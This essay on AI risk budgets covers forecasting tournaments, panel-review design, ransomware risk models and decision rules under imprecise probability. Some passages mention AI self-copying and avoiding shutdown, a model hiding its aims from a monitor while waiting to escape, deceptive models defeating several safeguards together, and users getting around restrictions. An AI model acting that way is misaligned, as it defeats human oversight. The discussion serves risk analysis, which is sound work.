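The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Argument doesn't explain all of this narrowing. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. News influenced the six at least as much as the skeptics' arguments did, which is mildly encouraging for a review meant to respond to events.

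Each camp could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. The skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants argued that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Some of the disagreement came from the definition and the deadline. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, still far apart but much closer in proportion. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned camp expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the camps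 gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of extinction or other severe harm from AI. A 75-year budget therefore requires forecasts for the period on which the camps disagree most.

### Questions that might change minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the institute collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the skeptics and the concerned camp was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if such a finding were made, and the concerned camp would be reassured if it were not.

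Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If each question closed the same share of the remaining gap, it would take 13 questions to halve the original gap. The researchers did not ask how people would respond to several surprises together, which might have a larger or smaller effect.

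A small expected change doesn't prove that people are stubborn. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for the other camp. A forecaster at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without that result, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, even though the reassuring result would cut the estimate by about three-quarters.

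The camps also wanted different evidence. The questions that were most informative to the concerned camp were mostly about research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic growth and most measures of AI ability had little effect on either camp, so a review that tracked only those would give neither much reason to change its estimates. Each camp also considered a change of mind among its own peers highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people trust their peers to have seen something new, but it means that a panel's members could shift their estimates together on weak evidence.

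### How the answer format changes the number

The institute also surveyed the public. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds of "1 in X". If the limit were 1%, the first estimate would be five times the limit and the second would be 150,000 times below it.

The two versions may have differed in more than format, because people who answered in odds also saw the odds of some rare events. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails. If the second group's estimates stayed high, the drop would more likely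 be due to the examples than to the format.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker among experts, most of whom had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than the one seen in the public would still matter. A tenfold drop would take the AI specialists' estimate of extinction from 3%, three times the limit, to 0.3%, less than a third of it. By comparison, eight weeks of debate lowered the concerned camp's median by only a fifth.

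Asking for percentages encourages answers between 1 and 99, while asking for odds may remind people of lotteries, so neither format is neutral. Reviewers would learn more by using both and publishing the difference in answers than by always using one.

### Forecasts that events have tested

Events have now settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

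| AI result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the specialists in 2030.

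The four results are not separate evidence for trusting the specialists, because the same rapid progress in language models led to all of them. A fairer measure is any one result alone, which favors the specialists over the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, the specialists' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did.

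The climate results are a reason not to give the specialists too much credit. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon removal.

Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. A regulator therefore can't yet use short-term scores to decide whose estimate of extinction to trust. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

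### How fast a standing panel changes its estimates

The institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

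Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. The larger rises and falls mostly cancelled out, which shows that a steady average can hide substantial changes in individual forecasts. Some of those changes may be noise.

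AI changed faster than the panel did. In the same survey, which opened on April 20, 2026, experts forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

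These results concern AI's abilities and importance, and people can revise those forecasts without changing their minds about catastrophe. The tournament's AI specialists put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, whereas the median expert on the institute's panel in 2026 put it at 2% or 10%, depending on how fast AI progressed. Both used the same definition of catastrophe, but their estimates may not be directly comparable.

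The apparent fall in experts' worry during four years in which AI beat most forecasts could come entirely from the new panel and the new wording. The 2026 panel includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, and its members answered separately for each scenario.

### A design for periodic review

To separate these causes, a review should change one thing at a time. Suppose a panel's median was 2% last year and the new headline figure is 6%, but some members are new and the organisers have rewritten the question. They could also collect the figures in between:

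| Who answers | Wording | Median | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members, last year | Old | 2% | |
| The same members, this year | Old | 3% | × 1.5 |
| The new panel, this year | Old | 4% | × 1.33 |
| The new panel, this year | New | 6% | × 1.5 |

The estimate has tripled, but only the first factor, 1.5, comes from people changing their minds. To fill in the last two rows, the organisers would give a random half of the panel the old wording and the other half the new wording. They could test answer formats the same way. Multiplying the changes works better than adding them because a format effect can span several powers of ten.

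Some members will leave, as half the tournament's experts did. If the least worried leave first, the median estimate will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. Members could serve overlapping terms of, for example, six years, with a third of the panel replaced every two years. Organisers would measure change only among people who answered both times. They should collect each member's estimate before any discussion and not remind members of last year's figure. They could also ask a random group again after two uneventful weeks to learn how much answers vary by chance.

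Even the change in returning members' estimates may not reflect new evidence. Members should therefore write down, before each period, how particular events would alter their estimates. The forecaster at 25%, for example, might say that a reassuring result would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Reviewers would then have reason to ask why if the estimate stayed at 25% after that result, or fell to 6% without any such result.

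The wording also has to cover awkward cases. In the spring of 2026, the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the company had already released them. That decision followed the rules, and relaxing them afterward would have made the forecasts impossible to compare. When the panel itself settles a question, new members could change the outcome as well as the forecast. For example, the institute treats artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists.

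Each round should include questions that can be resolved within a year or two, covering dangerous abilities, failed safeguards and deaths as well as AI test scores. Forty questions that all depend on the pace of AI progress would provide little more information than a handful of them. Until someone shows that short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy, forecasters' results on these questions are more useful for finding errors they share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve, than for deciding whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe should count most.

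This design would measure changes in the estimate much better than its level, which depends on who joins the panel at the start. After the 2023 debate, a panel of only the skeptics would have given a median of 0.12%, and a panel of only the concerned camp would have given 20%. A panel of all 22 would have given 2.2%, a figure none of them held. The parties could try to avoid this problem by requiring the panel's estimate to fall by a certain fraction each decade, whatever its starting point. But the two camps might not agree on the direction of change either, since in 2023 one median fell by a fifth while the other rose by a fifth.

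## Risk models and capability tests as sources of an estimate

A risk model estimates the harm from an AI system by dividing the path to that harm into steps and assigning a number to each step. Unlike surveys, which cover the risk from AI as a whole, a risk model starts from a particular system, so a regulator could in principle use one to decide how much a project should deduct from a budget. The best-developed public example concerns ransomware attacks, which already happen thousands of times a year. Its method is much harder to apply to the catastrophes a budget would limit.

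Touzet and colleagues define a risk model as a scenario, which sets out the causal steps from a danger to a harm, combined with an estimate of likelihood and severity. Nuclear engineers use event trees and fault trees to build both the scenario and the estimate. AI developers mostly publish the results of capability tests, which supply only some of the inputs to a risk model. A test can show that an AI model finds software flaws, but not how many criminals would use it, how well their victims would defend themselves or how much damage would follow.

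The probability of each step has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all companies would let an intruder in, and half would let an intruder spread through their network. The chance of both is 25% if the two weaknesses are unrelated, but 50% if the same companies have both.

### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. The one they document most fully covers gangs of about ten people who attack companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gangs steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The expected harm per year is

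harm = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated these inputs for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
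| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
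| Recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack has to get through all nine steps, so the chance of success is the product of the nine percentages, 6.4%. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would then succeed 128 times a year. At about $0.8 million per success, the total is $102 million.

Some of these inputs are little more than informed guesses. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They then estimated what share are large enough, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws, which left about ten. For the number of attempts, they tried three methods, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The two higher figures depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%, so an error in that rate would also distort the estimated number of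 attempts.

The result passes a rough check. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, and in 2024 they paid $813 million. There is no comparable record for checking a model of human extinction.

Setting every input to its low value gives an annual harm of about $29,000, and setting every input to its high value gives $16 billion. Both extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent, but such a wide range leaves a lot of room for a biased estimate. Lowering twelve inputs (the gangs, the attempts, the nine steps and the damage) by 10% each would keep them all inside their published ranges and cut the result by 72%, from $102 million to $29 million. A regulator would find it hard to prove that any one of these changes was unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could give companies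 an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

### From test scores to probabilities

To add AI to the model, researchers must translate test scores into changes in its inputs. No data connect the two directly, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts, as the nuclear industry does. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already tried this on a small scale and called the result a preliminary demonstration.

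Murray and colleagues used two tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test and asked experts what each input would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave new ones.

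Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and each had to make about 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers relied on five simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

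With AI as capable as it was in October 2025, the simulated experts' answers imply annual harm from these gangs of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. This roughly 200-fold range may be too narrow, because the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones did. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average.

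Better capability tests would help less than one might expect, because a hacking test gives little information about how many people will turn to crime. If AI made all nine steps certain to succeed, the success rate would rise from 6.4% to 100%, multiplying the harm by about 16. The number of gangs has no such ceiling, and if cheap AI let a thousand gangs do what ten do now, the harm would rise a hundredfold. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities like the number of gangs than about the steps.

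The model also leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can use all the AI's capabilities, because determined users have been able to get around developers' restrictions. They suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance of getting such access. Suppose unrestricted AI would raise the harm from $102 million to $300 million, but safeguards kept nine in ten gangs from getting unrestricted access. The harm would then be about $122 million. But if one gang published a way around the safeguards, all ten could use it, so the gangs' chances of access aren't independent.

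### Risk budgets for a developer and for one system

Campos and colleagues would use such models to turn a developer's risk budget into rules that engineers can follow. They connect the risk a developer may run, a model's score on a test, and the strength of its safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. In their example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must meet a specified level of security against theft to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If it can't, it must pause development.

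They call this an "illustrative fictional example" and acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. They did not derive the 60% from a risk model or test the rule on a real system. The rule works only if a Cybench score predicts real damage and preventing theft is the safeguard that matters. A criminal with an ordinary subscription wouldn't need to steal the model, so a working version would also need a limit on how easily customers can misuse it. Campos and colleagues propose separate measures for such misuse.

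*CENTRY* divides the budget for a single AI system among its datasets, hardware and models, and tries to track how much of each share the system is using while it runs. A monitoring program predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers which component caused any mismatch. It can then restrict that component, for example by reducing the system's computing power.

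This method assumes that the monitor can see everything the system receives and does, that the underlying risks change slowly, and that three components are enough. The paper acknowledges that the division is a convention rather than a claim about causes. Suppose a system's risk of helping to cause a pandemic would disappear if the developer either removed its virology data or halved its computing power. The whole risk could be attributed to either component, so any split between them is arbitrary. A system waiting for a chance to escape would also cause no surprise if it behaved as predicted in the meantime.

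The paper proves that a system would stay within its budget under certain conditions, including that the monitor's estimates are already well calibrated. It lists a framework and proofs as its contributions, but no trial on a deployed system.

### What companies say they will tolerate

A developer has to set a risk budget before it can divide one. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. On defining how much risk they would tolerate, nine companies scored below 10%, while Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. None of them expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

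Some companies came close on severity. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set none for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and declined to attach any criteria for acceptable risk. No company stated a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

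These scores measure only what companies had published, and a company may do more in private. But a regulator trying to add up the risks companies were willing to take would have had no figures to use. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. One of their example tolerances is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That event is far less severe than a global catastrophe, but the example shows that a very loose limit can look reasonable when nobody has agreed on a standard.

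### How quickly the inputs go stale

In February 2025, Anthropic's newest model could solve about 20% of the Cybench tasks. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% to 60%, depending on which of Murray and colleagues' figures one uses. A developer that had adopted the fictional 60% rule in February would have had about eight months to raise its security to the required level.

A test result could also go from one extreme to the other between one model and the next. If a model failed every time it tried to break into a simulated company network and its successor succeeded every time, an analyst would put the chance of success near zero using the older model's results and near 100% using the successor's.

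More runs of the older model would not prevent this mistake, because they limit only the estimate of that model's success rate, not the next model's. Ten failures in ten attempts give a 95% upper limit of about 26%, and a thousand failures in a thousand attempts would lower it to 0.3%.

The ransomware model's scale also stops at the hardest tasks in its two tests, so once AI can solve those, the estimate stays the same however much AI improves. Replacing the tests means asking the experts again, which takes weeks or months, and a developer may release another model in the meantime. Simulated experts are faster, but they were least reliable on the quantities that matter most.

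Parties to a budget could require a new estimate whenever a model passes a task that its predecessors failed, rather than once a year. They could also base each decision on the abilities they expect models to have by the end of the period the estimate covers. Both rules would make estimates higher and less precise, but an annual review using last year's tests could miss models going from always failing a task to always passing it.

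### Defined misuse and loss of control

The ransomware model works fairly well because ransomware attacks are common. Investigators know how the gangs operate, insurers and security companies publish average losses, and analysts can check the model's estimate against total payments. Even for ransomware, data on failed attacks are poor because neither criminals nor victims have much reason to report them.

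The model's output is also unsuitable for a budget because it measures average loss, while a budget limits the chance of a severe event. Its $102 million is the total for 128 attacks that cost less than $1 million each, none of which would come near the legal definitions of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss.

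A more basic difficulty is that analysts have no usable starting figure for a new kind of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium processing plant, the original estimate has zero attackers, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Analysts would have to invent a figure, and they can't do even that for scenarios nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a careful search might find some of the missing scenarios.

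Regulators could partly remedy this by adding an explicit allowance for scenarios the models leave out. If three of the last twenty serious AI incidents fitted none of the listed scenarios, they could raise the total by 3/17, or about 18%. This would be better than assuming the list is complete, but incidents that fall short of extinction may be a poor guide to how many routes to extinction are missing.

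There is no record of past crimes from which to estimate the probability of loss of control. Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that a model's behavior in the laboratory gives little certainty about its behavior elsewhere. Capability tests can show whether a model can copy itself or deceive its developer. An analyst would also need to know how likely the model is to try, and a model that recognized the test might hide this by behaving differently.

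The steps are also less independent than in a ransomware attack, where separate products and people defend different parts of a network. A deceptive model could defeat several safeguards at once, much as a power failure disables both of a reactor's electric pumps. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is deceptive enough to defeat all three would raise the chance of total failure to about 1 in 1,000. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this danger.

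### From single systems to a world total

The expected total loss is the sum of the separate expected losses, even when the events depend on one another. Adding the events' probabilities can overstate the chance that at least one of them occurs, but can't understate it. Making sure that the figures cover everything and count nothing twice is harder than adding them.

Coverage is far from complete even for ordinary cybercrime. The gangs in the ransomware model would collect about $21 million in ransom a year, less than 3% of the world total. Murray and colleagues kept narrowing their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and they concede that covering much more of the world's cyber risk would take many more models. Some scenarios also overlap. The one about criminals who steal and sell passwords includes losses from the buyers' later ransomware attacks, which a separate ransomware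 model might count again.

Adding up estimates for different AI systems can also give the wrong total, because criminals can switch between systems. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and access to one or more of them would let criminals cause an extra $100 million in damage in total. If each company reports how much the damage would fall without its own model, the reports add up to zero, because criminals could use another company's model instead. If each reports the extra damage criminals could cause with its model alone, the reports add up to $500 million.

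Companies' estimates can also share errors. If ten companies' estimates could each be wrong by a factor of ten, errors in different directions would partly cancel in the total. But if all ten companies wrongly assumed that models behave the same way in use as in tests, the resulting errors would not cancel.

A regulator could avoid most of the double counting by modelling all the systems together and then dividing the estimated risk among their developers. It would need test results and safeguard data from every major developer, including those in other countries, and a rule for dividing a risk that several developers create together.

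## Making decisions when the probability is imprecise

Surveys, forecasts and risk models may leave a regulator with a range of probabilities that extends above and below the limit. The instruction "Keep the risk below 2%" is then unclear, because a project can pass or fail depending on which part of the range the regulator uses. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and different rules would permit different projects under the same budget.

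### Ellsberg's urns

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they know them only partly or not at all. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates the difference with two urns. The first holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and the second holds 50 of each. A player names a color, draws a ball and wins $100 if the color matches. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but for either color they would rather draw from the second urn.

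No single probability of red in the first urn can explain these choices. Someone who prefers the second urn for red seems to think the chance of red in the first is below 50%. By the same reasoning, they seem to think the chance of black in the first is also below 50%, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

A third urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, they commonly switch, preferring "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, to "red or yellow". The statistician Leonard Savage had argued that a choice between two bets should not depend on outcomes for which both pay the same, so adding yellow should change nothing. Ellsberg reports that many thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with this principle.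 These observations were informal, and some later experiments have found the pattern less often.

Ellsberg considered ambiguity high when information is scarce or unreliable, or when people's expectations differ widely. AI catastrophe meets all three conditions, and published estimates of its probability range from below 0.01% to above 99%. "Deep uncertainty" is a worse situation, in which people can't agree on how the system works or what outcomes are possible.

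### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability represents a belief as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The lower and upper values are the lowest and highest probabilities any member gives. In the urn with three colors, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

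A range can show how much evidence lies behind a belief. In *Climate change assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) compare a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses with a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A single probability of heads would be 50% for both coins, while a range can be just 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second.

Others think that a decision-maker should always settle on one number. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the probabilities. A practical advantage is that a single number is always either above or below a limit. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* also defends single numbers, but gives a good example of how arbitrary they can be. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube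 of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to justify any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

Ranges can also arise when every estimate is precise. If two projects each carry a 1.2% risk and nobody knows how the risks are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 1.2% and 2.4%. It is 1.2% if the same hidden flaw would cause both catastrophes, and 2.4% if the two could never happen together. A limit of 2% falls inside that range, so the two estimates don't determine whether the projects together exceed it.

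### Different readings of the same limit

Suppose three experts put the risk of a project at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and the limit is 2%. The treaty's wording decides the outcome:

| The figure that must be below 2% | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower value | 0.1% | Pass |
| Median | 1% | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | Pass |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | Fail |
| Upper value | 20% | Fail |

A rule based on the lower value lets one optimist approve any project, while a rule based on the upper value lets one pessimist block any project. Pooled values fall between the two, but they also have weaknesses.

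The median is hard to manipulate. If the third expert raised their estimate from 20% to 90%, the median would still be 1%. But this also means the median doesn't reflect how high this pessimist's estimate is, even though a catastrophe is most likely if the pessimist is right.

The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equally important. This suits estimates that span several orders of magnitude, but one very low estimate can dominate the result. If the first expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean would drop a hundredfold to 0.013%. If any expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

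The arithmetic mean has the best justification as a probability. If a regulator thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their estimates, 7%. The third expert's estimate accounts for about 95% of that average, so the result depends heavily on whether that expert deserves equal weight.

Averaging experts' annual risk estimates can also misstate the risk over a longer period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when every member of a group considers two events independent, the group's average may not treat them as independent. If one expert estimates a constant annual risk of 0.01% and another estimates 1%, the cumulative risks over 75 years are 0.7% and 53%, which average 27%. A regulator who averaged the annual figures before compounding them would get 32%. Averaging the cumulative risks is correct, because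 each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the lower estimate is right.

Under a limit of 2%, a regulator could approve or reject the same technology depending on how it summarized the answers to one real survey. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, reports a survey of 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. On average, they gave a 23% chance that an uncontrolled AI would cause a catastrophe if people built general AI. Multiplying their average answers for six steps towards that outcome gave 19%. The essay's best estimate, which takes account of the spread of answers at each step, was 1.6%.

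The essay argues that when a catastrophe requires several steps, a low probability at any one of them makes the total low. If each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, the four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average is 25%. The essay is right that low-risk worlds could outnumber high-risk ones, and it sensibly recommends spending more to find out which kind we live in. But until we know, a regulator who considers the four cases equally likely faces a 25% risk.

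### Choosing by the worst estimate

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) provides the standard formal theory of caution under ambiguity. In this theory, a decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose a project gains 2 units if it goes well and loses 98 units if it causes a catastrophe. Its expected value is 2 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, so the value is zero when *p* is 2%. The three experts' estimates of *p* give expected values of 1.9, 1.0 and −18. Blocking the project has a value of 0 whichever expert is right, while the lowest value from allowing it is −18, so the rule blocks it. A limit on the upper value of *p* would block it too.

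Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is that a person who likes two options equally should like a mixture of them at least as much. Ellsberg's first urn shows why this is appealing. Someone who doesn't know the proportion of red balls can toss a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, and then has exactly a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the proportion.

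The rule gives the same answer as a limit on the upper value only if blocking the project is safe. If a less careful rival would build the system anyway, with the same benefits and a risk between 0.5% and 30%, the lowest value from blocking is −28, so allowing the project is the more cautious choice. Every developer could make this argument about its rivals, which is a reason to apply the limit to all of them.

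Critics object that the rule ignores every expert except the most pessimistic, so it would give the same result if a thousand experts said 0.1% and one said 20%. Ellsberg proposed a compromise that averages the best estimate and the worst reasonable one, with more weight on the best estimate when people have more confidence in it. If the best estimate is the median of 1%, it needs about 95% of the weight to bring the average down to 2%. Few people would have that much confidence in any estimate of AI risk. Still, the compromise limits how much to give up for caution, as people do in practice. Ellsberg found that many still preferred the urn with known contents when only 49 of its 100 balls would win, but switched to the other urn once the known odds became bad enough.

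A more demanding standard requires a choice to do at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice "objectively rational", and calls a choice "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. In the example with three experts, neither allowing nor blocking the project is objectively rational, so the outcome would depend on the default. The project would go ahead if regulators had to prove it dangerous, but not if developers had to prove it safe.

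### Caution that depends on the stakes

The IPCC often attaches two measures of uncertainty to a finding. One is a range of probabilities, such as "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. The other is a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Bradley and colleagues use a model by Hill to connect these measures to decisions.

In this model, experts sort probabilities into nested sets. The smallest set contains their best estimates. Each larger set adds less plausible ones, so the experts can be more confident that it includes the true probability. The decision-maker picks the set according to what is at stake. A small set may be enough for someone deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket, but a government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should use a larger one. The decision-maker then applies a rule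 such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's to the chosen set.

The IPCC reported with medium confidence that doubling CO2 was very unlikely to warm the planet by more than 6°C in the long run. Bradley and colleagues give an illustration consistent with that finding, in which the upper value of the probability range is 10% at medium confidence but 20% at high confidence. They recommend publishing findings at more than one confidence level. For an AI project, a panel might report a risk of 0.5% to 1.5% with medium confidence and 0.1% to 5% with high confidence. If the limit on the upper value were 2%, the project would pass at medium confidence but fail at high confidence.

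Under this arrangement, the panel of scientists reports what the evidence supports, and governments decide how confident they need to be. For a budget, governments would have to set that confidence level before seeing the probability ranges. Otherwise, they could choose whichever level allowed the projects they wanted.

The model is less useful for the largest dangers. If the possible loss is human extinction, the stakes are always high enough to require a very large set of probabilities, so the rule becomes almost as strict as a limit on the pessimist's estimate. The model would be more useful for a limited test that developers could stop, or for a separate limit on events with 50 deaths.

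Adding up the risks of separate projects causes another problem. Suppose panels report with high confidence that each of ten projects has a risk below 0.1%. In Hill's model, we can then be equally confident that the total is below 1%. But if "high confidence" means that a panel is right nine times in ten, and the panels' errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Bradley and colleagues accept that some people may find the model's treatment of joint confidence implausible. They also call for a common scale, so that "high confidence" means the same thing to every group of experts.

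Critics have also objected to giving up precision to gain confidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend the practice in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, a reply to one critique of their related work. They attribute the objection to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC's task.

### Policies that work across many models

Robust decision making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed for deep uncertainty, starts with policies instead of probabilities. Analysts run each policy through many models of the future, look for the conditions under which it fails badly, and revise it. They want a policy that does acceptably in nearly all the models, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Ellsberg described a similar aim in 1961, when he defended choosing actions whose expected value changes little across the reasonable probabilities.

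A regulator using this method would consider more than approval and rejection. Suppose that developers could first run a test that delays the project at a cost of 0.5 units. If the third expert is right, the test exposes the danger 19 times in 20 and the developers stop. If either of the others is right, the project passes. The expected values are:

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 20% |
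|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 1.9 | 1.0 | −18 |
| Test first | 1.4 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

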